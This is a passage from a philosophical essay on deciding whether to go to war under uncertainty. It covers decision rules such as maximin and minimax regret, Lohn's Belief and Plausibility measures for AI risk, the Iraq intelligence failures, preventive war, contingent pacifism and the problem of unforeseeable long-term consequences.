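A cautious rule is to choose an option only if it is at least as good as the alternative at every probability in the range. The government would fight if the range were 35 to 60 per cent, but not if it were 5 to 25 per cent. A range of 10 to 60 per cent includes the break-even point, so the rule gives no answer. The main objection to ranges is that this tends to happen precisely when the forecast is poor. *Can free evidence be bad?* adds the more technical objection that Good's theorem fails under the plausible decision rules for people who use ranges, so someone may have reason to refuse free information.

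Maximin means choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. In the example, the worst result is −20 if the government fights and 0 if it holds back, so it holds back. The rule resembles some versions of the precautionary principle, which calls for avoiding serious harm even without proof that it is likely.

The main objection to maximin is that it considers only the worst case. The government would still hold back if the top of the range rose from 60 to 95 per cent. If its officials could not rule out a zero chance of winning, it would never fight, however much was at stake.

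Maximin makes more sense when somebody else knows more and has different interests. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider a regulator who does not know what an AI company has learned or how far its interests depart from society's. They show that limiting how fast the company may expand its technology, and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives, does as well as any rule can in the worst case. Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), found that rules without this property can perform extremely badly. An invading army is also an informed opponent, but a government facing one still has to decide how much of its chance of success to give up for protection against the worst case.

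Under minimax regret, the government picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes an option's maximum regret as its greatest distance from the best choice for the situation that turns out to be real. If the true chance is 10 per cent, the government should have held back, so fighting has a regret of 20. If the true chance is 60 per cent, it should have fought, so holding back has a regret of 30. Fighting has the smaller maximum regret, so the government fights.

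Manski and two colleagues used this rule to compare climate policies, because several dozen groups run climate models and nobody can tell which model is best. With only two options, though, a government that uses the rule instead of naming a single probability makes the same choice as if it had named the midpoint of the range, here 35 per cent.

A more common objection is that an option nobody chooses can reverse the decision. The government might, for example, have a third option, which is to give up the country's weapons in return for better terms. Compared with not fighting, this is worth 15 units if the army's chance is 10 per cent, and −40 if it is 60 per cent, because the country has given up a force that could have protected it. Disarming has a maximum regret of 70, so the government won't choose it. But the option raises the maximum regret of fighting to 35, because disarming would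 have been the best choice if the army was weak. The maximum for holding back is still 30, so the government that was going to fight now holds back, although neither its forecasts nor the value of fighting has changed.

The two kinds of regret also need not count equally. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of statistical methods for policy, describes a version by the economist Aleksey Tetenov that weights the loss from wrongly acting differently from the loss from wrongly holding back. If the government counts the regret of a mistaken war double, the regret for fighting is 40 and the regret for holding back is 30, so it holds back. Someone who believes that killing needs a special justification might accept that weighting, whereas someone who thinks an invaded people should have the benefit of the doubt might reverse it. The choice of weighting is a moral judgment that better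 forecasts would not settle.

All these rules require the government to list the possibilities in advance. Manski acknowledges that decision theory does not try to deal with outcomes nobody has thought of. It also doesn't account for consequences too distant for anyone to list.

### Lohn's alternative for AI risk

Estimates of the risk from AI have a weaker basis than estimates about war, because an AI catastrophe has never happened. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) cites a study in which a group worried about AI put the probability of it causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.25, and a sceptical group put it at 0.001. Lohn, a senior fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks that asking for a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance.

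In his example, someone has seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the "Belief" in a star is 1/6. As many as four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. A person asked for a probability might say 1/3, going by the sides already seen. The gap between Belief and Plausibility comes from the three unseen sides, and it would disappear if someone looked at them.

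Lohn would have each expert divide 100 per cent between certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The worried group's 0.25 could then mean 25 per cent certainty of catastrophe and 75 per cent certainty of safety, or it could mean 0.1 per cent certainty of catastrophe, 0.3 per cent certainty of safety and 99.6 per cent ignorance. The ratio of catastrophe to safety is the same in both cases, but a minister would probably respond to the two cases differently. The worried and sceptical groups could even agree on how strong the evidence for catastrophe is and disagree only about the evidence against it.

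His method also implies that discounting a forecast that AI is fairly safe leaves an analyst with less reason to expect a catastrophe and less reason to rule one out. Suppose an expert assigns 20 per cent belief to catastrophe and 80 per cent to safety. An analyst who considers the expert only 30 per cent reliable multiplies both figures by 0.3, which leaves 6 per cent for catastrophe, 24 per cent for safety and 70 per cent for ignorance. Belief in catastrophe falls from 20 to 6 per cent, but its Plausibility, which includes the ignorance, rises from 20 to 76 per cent.

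When a forecast is unreliable, Lohn's calculation leaves the analyst in ignorance, whereas Bayes' rule leaves the analyst close to the starting probability. Lohn's calculation suits risks with no history. For war, it would discard useful information unless the analyst added the record of past wars as a separate source of evidence.

Combining experts' estimates is harder. In one of Lohn's examples, two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of catastrophe and assign the rest of their certainty to safety. One standard method, Dempster's rule, gives 4.2 per cent for both Belief and Plausibility. Another, Yager's rule, treats the experts' disagreement as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3 per cent and a Plausibility of 32 per cent. Both combined Beliefs are lower than either expert's own because each expert supplies strong evidence of safety. If the two had merely read the same articles,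 they would not be independent, and the analyst should use a method closer to averaging instead of either rule.

Lohn admits that these methods sometimes give paradoxical results, and that experts may be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability, which they have practised more. He advises policymakers to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against it.

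Even with those answers, they would still not know whether to go ahead. If a service that is 30 per cent reliable gives an invaded country a 10 per cent chance of victory, Lohn's method turns that into a Belief in victory of 3 per cent and a Plausibility of 73 per cent. The break-even point of 30 per cent lies between them, so the government has a more exact measure of its uncertainty but still has to choose between rules like maximin and minimax regret.

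## Whether just cause, right intention and authority escape the objection

Governments make mistakes about whether they have a just cause, a good motive or the authority to fight, as well as about a war's likely success and harm. If the risk of error disqualifies the prudential criteria, it should disqualify the deontological ones too. If this equal-exposure reply is right, Johnson's ranking only moves the decision from one set of unreliable judgments to another.

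In a note to *Preventive War and the Epistemological Dimension of the Morality of War*, Dipert (2006) comes close to making this reply. Jeff McMahan was wary of first strikes because states are notoriously bad at reading their adversaries' intentions and predicting what they will do. Dipert sees no reason to single out intentions, since people are also fallible about everything else they must judge under the just war criteria. He complains that writers on war discuss what must be true for a war to be just but mostly ignore how well a government has to know it.

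Excusing reasonable mistakes would help the prudential criteria as much as the deontological ones. A defender of the deontological criteria could answer that a government needs only a reasonable belief in its cause, so an honest mistake does not make the war wrong. But a government can also believe reasonably, and mistakenly, that it will win.

### Iraq's weapons

In their joint National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, the US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons and was continuing its nuclear programme. They had moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented because it saw no compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to acquire nuclear weapons. The agencies had low confidence in their judgments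 about when Saddam Hussein would use weapons of mass destruction and whether he would secretly attack the United States.

Political leaders expressed fewer reservations. Tony Blair, the British prime minister, wrote in September 2002 that he believed the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam was still producing chemical and biological weapons. Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the UN Security Council in February 2003 that he was presenting "facts and conclusions based on solid intelligence". By then UN inspectors had been back in Iraq for over two months. On 7 March, about two weeks before the invasion, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, reported that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme.

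After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. It concluded in 2004 that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons and ended its nuclear programme in 1991, although Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended. Also in 2004, the US Senate's intelligence committee found that the agencies had overstated most of the estimate's main judgments or lacked the intelligence to support them. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" about almost all of Iraq's weapons. Much of their case on biological weapons came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up. In Britain, the Chilcot inquiry concluded in 2016 that the government had presented the threat with unjustified certainty and had gone to war before it was a last resort.

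The intelligence agencies were most confident that Iraq already had weapons of mass destruction, and they were wrong. They admitted that they knew little about what Saddam would do. The narrow military forecast of a quick victory was correct, and Baghdad fell in about three weeks. A government that dropped the prudential criteria because forecasts are unreliable would still have relied on just cause, the criterion on which it was most confidently mistaken. That mistake also invalidated any estimate of proportionality, because the main expected benefit was removing weapons that did not exist.

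A false belief may still have been reasonable. Dipert thinks that it was highly rational in 2003 to believe Iraq had chemical weapons, but that the evidence for nuclear and biological weapons almost certainly fell short of what a preventive war requires. He also doubts that chemical weapons alone were a serious enough threat to justify one. The Senate committee's findings cast doubt even on his first judgment, because they suggest that a careful reader of the same reports would have been much less sure that Iraq had chemical weapons.

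### A ruler's duty to examine his cause

In *On the Indians, or on the Law of War*, Vitoria argued that a ruler's belief that a war is just is not always enough to make it so. He observed that rulers nearly always think they are in the right. If sincere belief were enough, a great many wars would be just on both sides. All the combatants would then be innocent, and none could lawfully kill the others. A ruler's opinion must therefore meet the standard of a wise person's judgment. Only one side can actually be in the right, although an unavoidable mistake may excuse the people who make it.

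Vitoria held that a ruler must examine his cause with great care and listen to those who oppose the war. He wanted the decision to rest on the judgment of many wise and upright men, not on that of the king alone or with a few advisers. Royal councillors must examine the cause too, because they could stop an unjust war and share the blame if they neglect to. Ordinary subjects may rely on their superiors, unless the signs of injustice are so plain that ignorance is no excuse.

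This procedure guards against haste and flattery, but less against bad information, because a large council that reads only Curveball's story will be little better informed than the king. Hearing the other side also helps only if the ruler might change his mind. In 2003 the American government went to war despite dissenters worth hearing, including the State Department's analysts and the nuclear inspectors.

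Vitoria also gives a rule for doubt that survives the examination. If the king of France lawfully holds Burgundy and the emperor has a plausible claim to it, the emperor may not try to take it by force while the question remains open. France must examine the claim fairly but may keep the territory if no clear answer emerges. Otherwise each side could keep retaking the land from the other, and the war would never end. Applying the rule requires knowing who lawfully holds the territory, but it doesn't require probabilities. Because the rule is against starting wars, it does not put the same burden on an invaded country.

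### Striking before an attack

A pre-emptive war is a first strike against an attack that seems about to happen, while a preventive war is a first strike against one that may be years away. In a preventive war, just cause depends on a forecast of that attack, and calling just cause a deontological criterion does not make the forecast more reliable.

Dipert goes further and argues that even after an invasion, fighting back is justified by the harm the invader is still going to do, and the past attack is only strong evidence of that harm. He adds that before modern communications, a government might learn of a distant attack from a messenger or a letter that someone could have forged. A government with satellites and intercepted messages may now have better evidence of a coming attack than earlier governments had of a past one. He concludes that if those earlier wars of defence were justified,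 some preventive wars are too.

Dipert would allow a nation to attack first if the threat to it is grave, the enemy's attack will eventually come and will be unjust, and waiting seriously increases the danger. The government must have strong evidence for each of these conditions, and its sources must usually have been right in the past. In his example, a violent neighbour who has attacked your family and sworn to do it again receives a mortar that could kill you all. The police will not help, and you do not know when the neighbour will fire. Dipert thinks you may attack first.

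He thinks imminence matters mainly because people usually know more if they wait. The more certain a government already is, the less it has to wait before it may strike. If it somehow knew for certain that a neighbour would attack in two years, and striking now would save many lives, he thinks a strike would be permissible and probably obligatory.

Dipert also ran computer simulations of repeated conflict between two players. Some strategies mostly returned whatever the other player had just done. Others sometimes struck first when the opponent was about to attack, but made some first strikes by mistake. The strategies that sometimes struck first often did better, and total destruction fell under some settings. Destruction increased once mistakes rose much above 10 per cent. He therefore suggests that a government should be about 90 per cent accurate, although he says this figure depended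 heavily on the values he put into the model.

The simulations show only what could happen if governments were that accurate. Even with 90 per cent accuracy, most preventive wars could be mistakes. Suppose a government has 200 hostile rivals over its history, and 10 of them would eventually attack. Its intelligence service identifies 9 of these but also wrongly accuses 19 of the other 190, or 10 per cent. If the government attacks all 28, about two-thirds of its preventive wars are mistakes. For only a tenth of them to be mistakes, the service could wrongly accuse just one of the 190. A government that waits until foreign troops cross its border mostly avoids this problem, because countries that mean no harm rarely appear to be invading.

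In Dipert's own account, President Eisenhower rejected a preventive attack when the Soviet Union acquired thermonuclear weapons in 1953, mainly because one attack could not have removed the threat permanently. He also thought the Soviet leaders could be deterred, but almost all his advisers disagreed. If they had been in charge, their mistaken forecast of Soviet intentions might have started a nuclear war.

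One check Dipert proposes is whether other countries with their own intelligence services agree. He thinks the opposition of France, Germany and others in 2003 was evidence that the United States lacked sufficient grounds, but that support from Britain, Italy, Spain and Poland was probably enough to meet this condition. This test seems too easy to pass, since allies may want to stay on good terms with the country asking and may have read the same reports.

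### Rodin's objection from rights

The philosopher David Rodin rejects preventive war. Byrne (2011), reviewing a collection of essays that Rodin edited with Henry Shue, reports Rodin's view that nobody can accurately establish a war's "long-term balance of consequences". On that point, Rodin and Dipert disagree about the evidence. But Rodin also doubts a prediction that counts against preventive war. In an interview with Gildea, *What Counts as a War of Self-Defence?* (2026), he accepts that a rule allowing preventive war sounds destabilising, since hostile states could each cite their fear of the other. But he says there is little good evidence for this, and that there are persuasive arguments on the other side.

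For that reason Rodin relies mainly on rights. In one of his examples, a man is having an affair with a violently jealous man's wife. He sees the husband looking through papers that include a letter about the affair, and knows almost for certain that the husband will find it and try to kill him. Rodin thinks the lover is not permitted to kill the husband first, because the husband has not yet done anything to lose his right not to be attacked. It would be different if the husband had already started a machine that would kill the lover in a year, because the attack would then be under way.

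The real disagreement between Dipert and Rodin is over whether a sufficiently certain forecast can justify a first strike. Dipert thinks it can, while Rodin denies this even when the forecast is nearly perfect. Better intelligence would therefore make preventive war easier to justify on Dipert's view, but it would not answer Rodin's main objection.

On Rodin's view, just cause can also escape part of the equal-exposure reply. He requires a wrongful act already committed, preferably one outsiders can observe, such as pulling a knife. A court or a foreign government can investigate such an act more easily than it can predict what a rival will want in five years.

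But it can be hard to say when a wrongful attack has begun. One could argue that a state which threatens its enemy and builds a powerful weapon is already conspiring to attack. Rodin answers that a government which announces a policy of preventive war is also declaring that it may attack and preparing to do so. If such a conspiracy justified a first strike, its rivals would be justified in striking it first. Mises Review quotes a similar point about the 2003 war. The American case rested on Iraq's weapons, its recent aggressive war and its threatening language, and the same charges could be made against the United States.

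Rodin still relies on predictions when he discusses nuclear weapons. He would not require a government to wait until a missile is in the air. Asked what could justify attacking Iran, he mentions actual attacks, but also evidence that it had, or was very close to having, nuclear weapons and was very likely to try to use them. Judging that a state is "very likely" to try to use a weapon requires forecasting an adversary's choice.

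Other writers allow preventive war under strict conditions. Shue would permit an early attack that is urgent, aims only to remove the danger, follows principles other countries could accept and relies on well-verified intelligence. According to Cook (2010), he has in mind a last chance to stop a certain and massive threat. Byrne reports that Shue admits these conditions are extremely hard to meet. In *Preventive War, What Is It Good For?*, Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) judges the Iraq war morally wrong but defends some exceptional preventive wars on the basis of their consequences. Byrne adds that Sinnott-Armstrong wants an impartial body to approve them and the attacker to pay reparations if its intelligence proves faulty. Reparations could not undo the deaths, but they would give a government a reason not to exaggerate its evidence.

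*Rethinking Preemption and Prevention* instead emphasises certainty that someone will violate others' rights. It concedes that certainty about distant events may be hard to achieve in practice and may require access to the future.

### Motives and authority

Judging right intention requires no information about the enemy's weapons, but it is the hardest of the deontological criteria to check. A president may want to remove a threat and also to win an election, and may not know which mattered more. A government is a group of people who may support the same war for different reasons. Outsiders have even less evidence. Rodin finds it very difficult to tell what the United States wanted from its 2026 war with Iran, since officials sometimes spoke of regime change and sometimes of stopping a nuclear weapon. LSE's announcement of a lecture on that war, *The ethics of foreign intervention* (2026),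 raises the intentions of those who intervene as an open philosophical question.

A government's conduct provides some evidence of its intentions. If it says on what terms it will stop fighting, and stops when it gets them, its stated aim was probably sincere. But most of this evidence appears only after the war has started. Dipert reports that Grotius gave intention a smaller role and allowed a state to change its intentions during a war without losing its justification. On Braun's reading of Aquinas, by contrast, right intention itself requires a forecast of whether the war will bring a just peace.

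Authority is much easier to check. Vitoria said that a complete community, one with its own laws, council and magistrates, has the right to make war. Castile and Venice qualified, but the Duke of Alva did not, because his lands were part of Castile. Today a lawyer who knows nothing about the enemy can usually tell who may declare war under a country's constitution.

Disputes over authority remain, especially for rebels, who cannot cite a constitution. They may claim to represent the people, but fighting makes it hard to find out how many people agree. Vitoria allowed an exception that might help them. If one city attacks another and their king fails to act, the injured city may go beyond self-defence and make war, provided it has no other adequate protection. The exception therefore requires most of the last-resort test, because the city's leaders must judge that the king will not help and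 that nothing milder will stop the attacks.

States also face disputes over international law. On one view, summarised by Carnegie Council, only the UN Security Council may authorise preventive force, and individual states would regain the right only if the Security Council proved wholly ineffective. Dipert replies that the Security Council's approval cannot make a war moral, because its members need moral principles to decide what to approve. Better forecasts would do little to resolve this disagreement about law and ethics.

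Authority is easy to establish, but it rules out few wars between states. Congress authorised the use of force against Iraq in 2002 and the House of Commons voted for the war just before it began, but these votes did not make the intelligence more accurate.

### How much safer claims about the present are

There is still a good case for treating the deontological criteria differently, because most of their claims are about the present or the past. People can often check such claims before a war begins, whereas a forecast of victory is tested mainly by the war itself. Claims about the present also involve fewer causal steps and do not depend on what an adversary will decide later.

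Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that a rival has a weapon. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the rival would use the weapon if it had one, and an 80 per cent chance that a war would then prevent this. The probability that all three are true is 36 per cent. A forecast that depends on a fact can never be more probable than the fact, and each further step usually lowers its probability.

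This argument is strongest for authority, at least for established governments. It is almost as strong for just cause when an invasion is under way, because thousands of people can see the invasion. On the morning of 24 February 2022, people could tell without intelligence reports that Russia had attacked Ukraine, but nobody knew how likely Ukraine was to hold Kyiv.

Just cause is much less able to escape the objection when it depends on hidden weapons. The claim that the weapons exist is about the present, but an adversary can still affect the evidence by concealing a programme or bluffing about one. The Iraq Survey Group thought Saddam had maintained some doubt about his weapons partly to deter Iran. Inspections can reduce such doubt over a few months if the government considering war waits for them, but they can rarely prove that a large country is hiding nothing.

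In a preventive war, just cause loses the advantage of being about the present, because it depends on what an adversary will later choose to do. The war may also destroy the evidence of whether the adversary would have attacked. If no attack comes, the war may have prevented it, or there may have been nothing to prevent. Right intention benefits least from being about the present, because even after the war there may be no way to find out the motive.

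Some claims are therefore better supported than others, and the division into deontological and prudential criteria is only a rough guide to which ones. The Belgian chief of staff had better grounds for his forecast in 1914 than American intelligence agencies had in 2002 for saying that Iraq possessed biological weapons. A government that wants to give less weight to weak evidence should look at how each judgment was reached. If it looks only at which criterion the judgment falls under, it may ignore a good forecast and act on a false report.

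### Refusing to fight because nobody can tell

Another response is to accept that none of the criteria fully escapes the objection and conclude that governments should not fight. Bazargan develops this view in *Varieties of Contingent Pacifism in War* (2014). Contingent pacifists accept that some wars are morally permissible but think it very unlikely that any given war is. In his "epistemic-based" version, Bazargan argues that governments should adopt a strong presumption against war because they too often judge an unjust war to be just, and fighting an unjust war is usually a grave wrong. This argument does not depend on just wars being rare.

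The presumption is weak for a government that has made no such mistakes in recent history, and much stronger for one that has culpably misjudged or lied about its wars, particularly if it has done nothing to prevent this from happening again. Evidence can override the presumption when the justice of a war is obvious. If a government with a bad record claims that a neighbour is committing genocide, its word is not enough, but people may support a war if they can confirm the facts by reliable and independent means.

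Bazargan's view is more plausible than a general ban, and the exception probably covers Ukraine's just cause, which anyone could confirm. It is less clear what the view implies about Ukraine's chances of success. Bazargan is concerned with doubt about whether a war is just. If a war must have reasonable prospects of success to be just, there can be doubt about whether it is just even when there is no doubt about the invasion. If a poor forecast of success were enough to trigger the presumption, his view would have the same problem that led Braun and Neilsen to question the success test.

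One objection is that refusing to fight also has victims, many of whom nobody will have foreseen. A government that stays out may not know which massacre it would have stopped, or whom an aggressor will attack next. Bazargan accepts that avoiding unjust wars means failing to fight some just ones. But he says his view never forbids a war that people have good reason to believe is just, because a government's past mistakes take that reason away. This may show that the government acted reasonably, but people would still die because no one intervened.

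Bazargan also argues that fighting both just and unjust wars would do more harm overall than almost never fighting. Suppose a government believes ten wars are just, but only four are, and each of the other six does 50 units more harm than good. Fighting all ten leaves the world 100 units worse off than fighting none if each just war does 50 units more good than harm, but 100 units better off if each just war does 100 units more good than harm. Bazargan gives no figures for how often governments are wrong or how much good their just wars do. Comparing the two policies would require estimating the consequences of many wars and of the decisions not to fight them, which is harder than predicting who will win one war.

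Bazargan's second argument relies less on these estimates. He thinks committing a harm is worse than allowing a similar one, so a government may have to refuse to fight even if refusing makes things somewhat worse overall. But he accepts that this reason is outweighed if refusing would make things much worse. Someone still has to predict whether it would, which raises the question of whether any moral rule can avoid the problem of unreliable forecasts.

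In Rwanda in 1994, extremists killed hundreds of thousands of people, mostly Tutsi, while foreign governments held back. UN peacekeepers in the country reported the killings, so Bazargan's exception for independently confirmed cases might have allowed a rescue. Cases are harder when the only warning comes from a government that has been wrong before.

A policy of almost never fighting also affects whether a country can fight when war is justified. Bazargan compares war with terrorism, which might be permissible very rarely, but not often enough to justify a government department that trains terrorists. If governments treated war the same way and kept no armies, they could not respond even to an obviously unjust invasion. His more flexible version would let countries with good records keep their armies, though a country may have a good record only because nobody has tested it.

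The presumption is easiest to defend when a government with a record of serious mistakes proposes a preventive war, because false alarms are likely and there is usually time to check. The United States went to war with Iran in 2026 partly over a possible nuclear weapon, 23 years after it had been wrong about Iraq's. Rodin points out that an earlier agreement with Iran had limited its uranium enrichment and let inspectors see what it was doing. On Bazargan's view, no one should accept the case for war from a government with that record without independent evidence of the kind inspectors can provide.

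## Consequences too distant to foresee

Inspectors can find out whether a country is building a nuclear weapon, but they can't predict how a war to stop it would affect the region over the next century. Most of the forecasts discussed so far cover a few months or years, but a war also changes the lives of people born long afterwards, who may greatly outnumber everyone its planners considered. If effects on those people matter as much as near-term effects, a government that could forecast the fighting perfectly could still have almost no idea whether the war would do more good than harm.

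### Moore's rules and Keynes's reply

The philosopher G. E. Moore raised this problem in *Principia Ethica* (1903). He thought the right act was the one with the best total results over an infinite future. In the fifth chapter, *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, he wrote that it was difficult to see how anyone could establish even a probability that one act will have better total results than another. People who compare acts by their foreseeable effects must assume that the act with the better foreseeable effects generally has the better total effects too. Moore tentatively defended this assumption on the grounds that an act's effects become so thinly spread over time that they hardly matter.

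Moore still doubted that people could judge particular cases well. If keeping a rule, such as the ban on murder, is useful in the great majority of cases, someone who thinks they have found an exception is more likely to be wrong than right. They probably also want what breaking the rule would get them, which biases their judgment. Moore therefore advised people always to keep rules that are both generally useful and generally observed. He thought they should judge the effects directly where no such rule exists.

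Moore was writing about individuals. For governments, the closest equivalent to the rule against murder may be the rule against attacking other states, which would have counted against invading Iraq but not against Ukraine's defence. But governments break that rule much more readily than people commit murder, so it is less clearly established. Showing that it does good over centuries would also require the kind of evidence that Moore thought nobody had.

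The economist John Maynard Keynes replied in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921) that Moore had shown only that we cannot be certain about distant effects, which does not rule out a probability. Suppose one of two acts will do more good in the near future, and nothing we know distinguishes their distant effects. Keynes thought that act was probably the better one. He relied on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no more reason to expect one than another.

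If Keynes is right, our ignorance of the distant future is not a reason to follow Moore's rules. People are still biased and still make mistakes about near effects, and for governments those are probably the more important reasons to follow the rules.

### Lenman's objection

In his 2000 paper *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, James Lenman renewed the criticism of consequentialism, the view that an act's consequences alone determine whether it is right. In his best-known example, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, who turns out to be a distant ancestor of Hitler.

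Moore's idea that effects fade does not fit such cases. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Greaves explains why with the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. The delay is enough for a different sperm to fertilise the egg, so a different child will be born, and everything that child does will be partly an effect of the help. The number of people affected grows with each generation. A war disrupts millions of people's daily lives, so it must change who is born on a much larger scale.

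Lenman also imagines the Allied commanders before D-Day choosing between two beaches. One is probably much better for defeating Hitler, but they have no idea which. They do know that landing at the first beach will break a dog's leg. Lenman thinks the dog's injury gives them at best an extremely weak reason to choose the second, because so much more is at stake. He thinks foreseeable effects are similarly tiny beside unforeseeable ones in most decisions. He prefers an ethics concerned with character, mutual respect and people's own local projects.

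Some replies defend consequentialism without helping a minister decide whether to send troops. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, a reply that shares its title with Lenman's paper, argues that the question of what matters is separate from whether we can reliably track it. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, holds that the argument should trouble consequentialists no more than general scepticism troubles people who believe in a real world.

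The economist Tyler Cowen gives more practical help in *The Epistemic Problem Does Not Refute Consequentialism* (2006). He replaces the dog with a hundred civilians who will die if the Allies land at the first beach. The commanders still know no more about the distant future, but they should obviously choose the second beach. Cowen suspects that the dog seems unimportant because people compare complicated options only roughly. Someone who considers Beethoven and Mozart about equally great would not change their mind if one more Beethoven piano piece were discovered, but fifty more symphonies as good as his Fifth would convince them that Beethoven was greater.

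Cowen also points out that people almost always know something about the main issue. If one beach would be better in a windstorm, even a small chance of a windstorm gives the commanders a reason to land there. That reason may be slight, and even the best available policy may be unlikely to be right. He imagines a political view with a 2 per cent chance of being correct, when each rival view has a 1.5 per cent chance. Its supporters should follow it without being arrogant about it.

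He argues that if the distant future is truly incalculable, a small chance that the world will end soon should decide the matter, because only near effects are then left to consider. This works if the distant effects add nothing to the expected value of either option, as Keynes supposed, but not if we have no idea what they add, because we can't treat an unknown quantity as zero.

### Greaves on simple and complex cases

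Greaves distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. In simple cases, for every story about how an act might lead to some distant disaster, there is an equally plausible one in which not acting leads to it. In complex cases, there are specific reasons to expect one option to have better distant effects and different reasons to expect the other to, and it is unclear how to weigh them. She gives going to war as an example of a complex case.

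A government is deciding whether to send troops to stop a civil war abroad. Its forecasters expect the intervention to save 20,000 lives over five years, after subtracting the deaths it causes. The troops will also delay traffic, change who meets whom, and so change which children are born. A child born because of the intervention could become a tyrant, but so could a child who will be born only if the troops stay at home. The government has no reason to think either more likely, so these possibilities do not change the expected value of intervening.

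Unforeseeable effects will not cancel out, as Greaves emphasises. Suppose a rescue saves 100 people and has a million later effects, each independent and equally likely to save one life or end one. The later effects will typically leave a net gain or loss of about 1,000 lives. The rescue then has only about a 54 per cent chance of turning out better than doing nothing, although its expected benefit is still 100 lives. A government may therefore have good reason to act even though it can never be confident that acting will turn out best.

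Lenman objects that the principle of indifference is false because it gives contradictory answers. Suppose someone is about to take a book from a shelf, and we know nothing about its colour. We could give red a probability of one half by dividing the possibilities into red and not red, or one tenth by listing ten colours. Greaves agrees that the unrestricted principle fails, but she thinks some restricted version must be right, because doctors and statisticians rely on similar reasoning. The principle applies much more clearly to the paired stories about tyrants than to the books, since the two stories differ only in which act comes first.

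The intervention also has distant effects that do not come in such pairs. It may deter other rulers from massacring their people, but it may also encourage rebels elsewhere to provoke a massacre in the hope of being rescued. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later rebels overthrew its ruler with NATO's help. That may have persuaded other governments to keep their own programmes. These are all real reasons for or against intervening, but they are of different kinds. Greaves denies that inconclusive arguments on both sides oblige anyone to treat the two sides as equally probable.

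She suggests representing this uncertainty with a set of probability estimates instead of a single one. Suppose the defensible estimates of the distant effects range from 60,000 lives lost to 40,000 saved. With the 20,000 lives saved in the first five years, the total ranges from 40,000 lost to 60,000 saved. One rule forbids an option only if an alternative is better on every estimate, so the government may either intervene or stay out. A stricter rule forbids an option if an alternative is better on any estimate, so the government may do neither. Under a third, there is no definite answer to whether intervening is permissible.

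Greaves thinks the third rule best explains why people find such choices so uncomfortable, but she is not sure the discomfort is justified. Choosing a degree or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people simply make those decisions. Someone who rejects sets of probabilities can also say that the government should act on its best single estimate.

*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. The example gives this criticism some support. Children who grow up after a successful intervention will have different schools, neighbours and memories from those who grow up in a long civil war, so even the stories about future tyrants may not be exact counterparts.

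### The paralysis argument

Someone might hope to avoid all this by basing decisions on duties, as the deontological criteria for war seem to. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, contend that unforeseeable effects are a greater problem for duty-based ethics than for consequentialism. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Almost anything you do will indirectly cause many serious harms and many benefits that you cannot foresee.
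2. You have no more reason to expect benefits than harms.
3. The reasons against causing a harm are stronger than the reasons for providing an equal benefit.
4. The reasons against causing a harm are also stronger than the reasons against allowing one.
5. The reasons for providing a benefit are not much stronger, if at all, than the reasons for letting it happen.
6. Unforeseeable effects therefore count against acting, and they are numerous enough to outweigh most foreseeable benefits.
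7. You should do as little as possible.

MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate the third step with a pair of enchanted dice in a sealed box. If you shake the box, you get a dollar, and the roll will either save a life or kill someone. You have no reason to expect one rather than the other. Most people who believe in duties would refuse to shake it. MacAskill and Mogensen think driving to the supermarket is much the same, because the drive changes who is born and so who later dies in car accidents.

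An example supports the fifth step. Suppose you have one vial of medicine, and you can either use it to save one person or leave it for someone else who will use it to save five. You should obviously leave it. But if providing a benefit mattered more than letting it happen, to the same degree that causing harm matters more than allowing it, you would have to save the one.

Even a small difference in weight between causing and preventing harm can change the decision. Suppose the intervention in the civil war will foreseeably save 20,000 lives, and over the following centuries will indirectly cause two million deaths and prevent two million. If those later deaths count equally, they cancel out and the government should intervene. If a death it causes counts just 2 per cent more than a death it prevents, the later effects count as 40,000 lives against intervening, twice the foreseeable benefit.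 Few people who think killing is worse than letting die would put the difference as low as 2 per cent.

MacAskill and Mogensen think the conclusion that people should sit still is absurd, and that it shows something is wrong with the usual view of duties. The conclusion would also be a poor argument for peace, because a government that keeps its troops at home still runs trains, schools and hospitals, all of which change who is born.

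### Ways out of paralysis

Lenman would leave unforeseeable effects out of moral decisions. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that nobody can decide which effects to leave out by setting a probability below which a harm does not matter. If a button's chance of killing one person were just below that threshold, and you learned that it might instead kill a million people with the same probability, you should clearly reconsider pressing it. This example defeats a fixed threshold, but it differs from the drive to the supermarket because pressing the button makes a death more likely, and nobody has any reason to think the drive does.

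That difference suggests a better reply. The drive seems justifiable to everyone because, beforehand, no particular person can expect to be worse off from it, and the driver gets some milk. MacAskill and Mogensen compare the drive to a town buying a computer-controlled ambulance that will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save more people on board. They think buying it would be wrong, even though everyone in the town might be safer on average.

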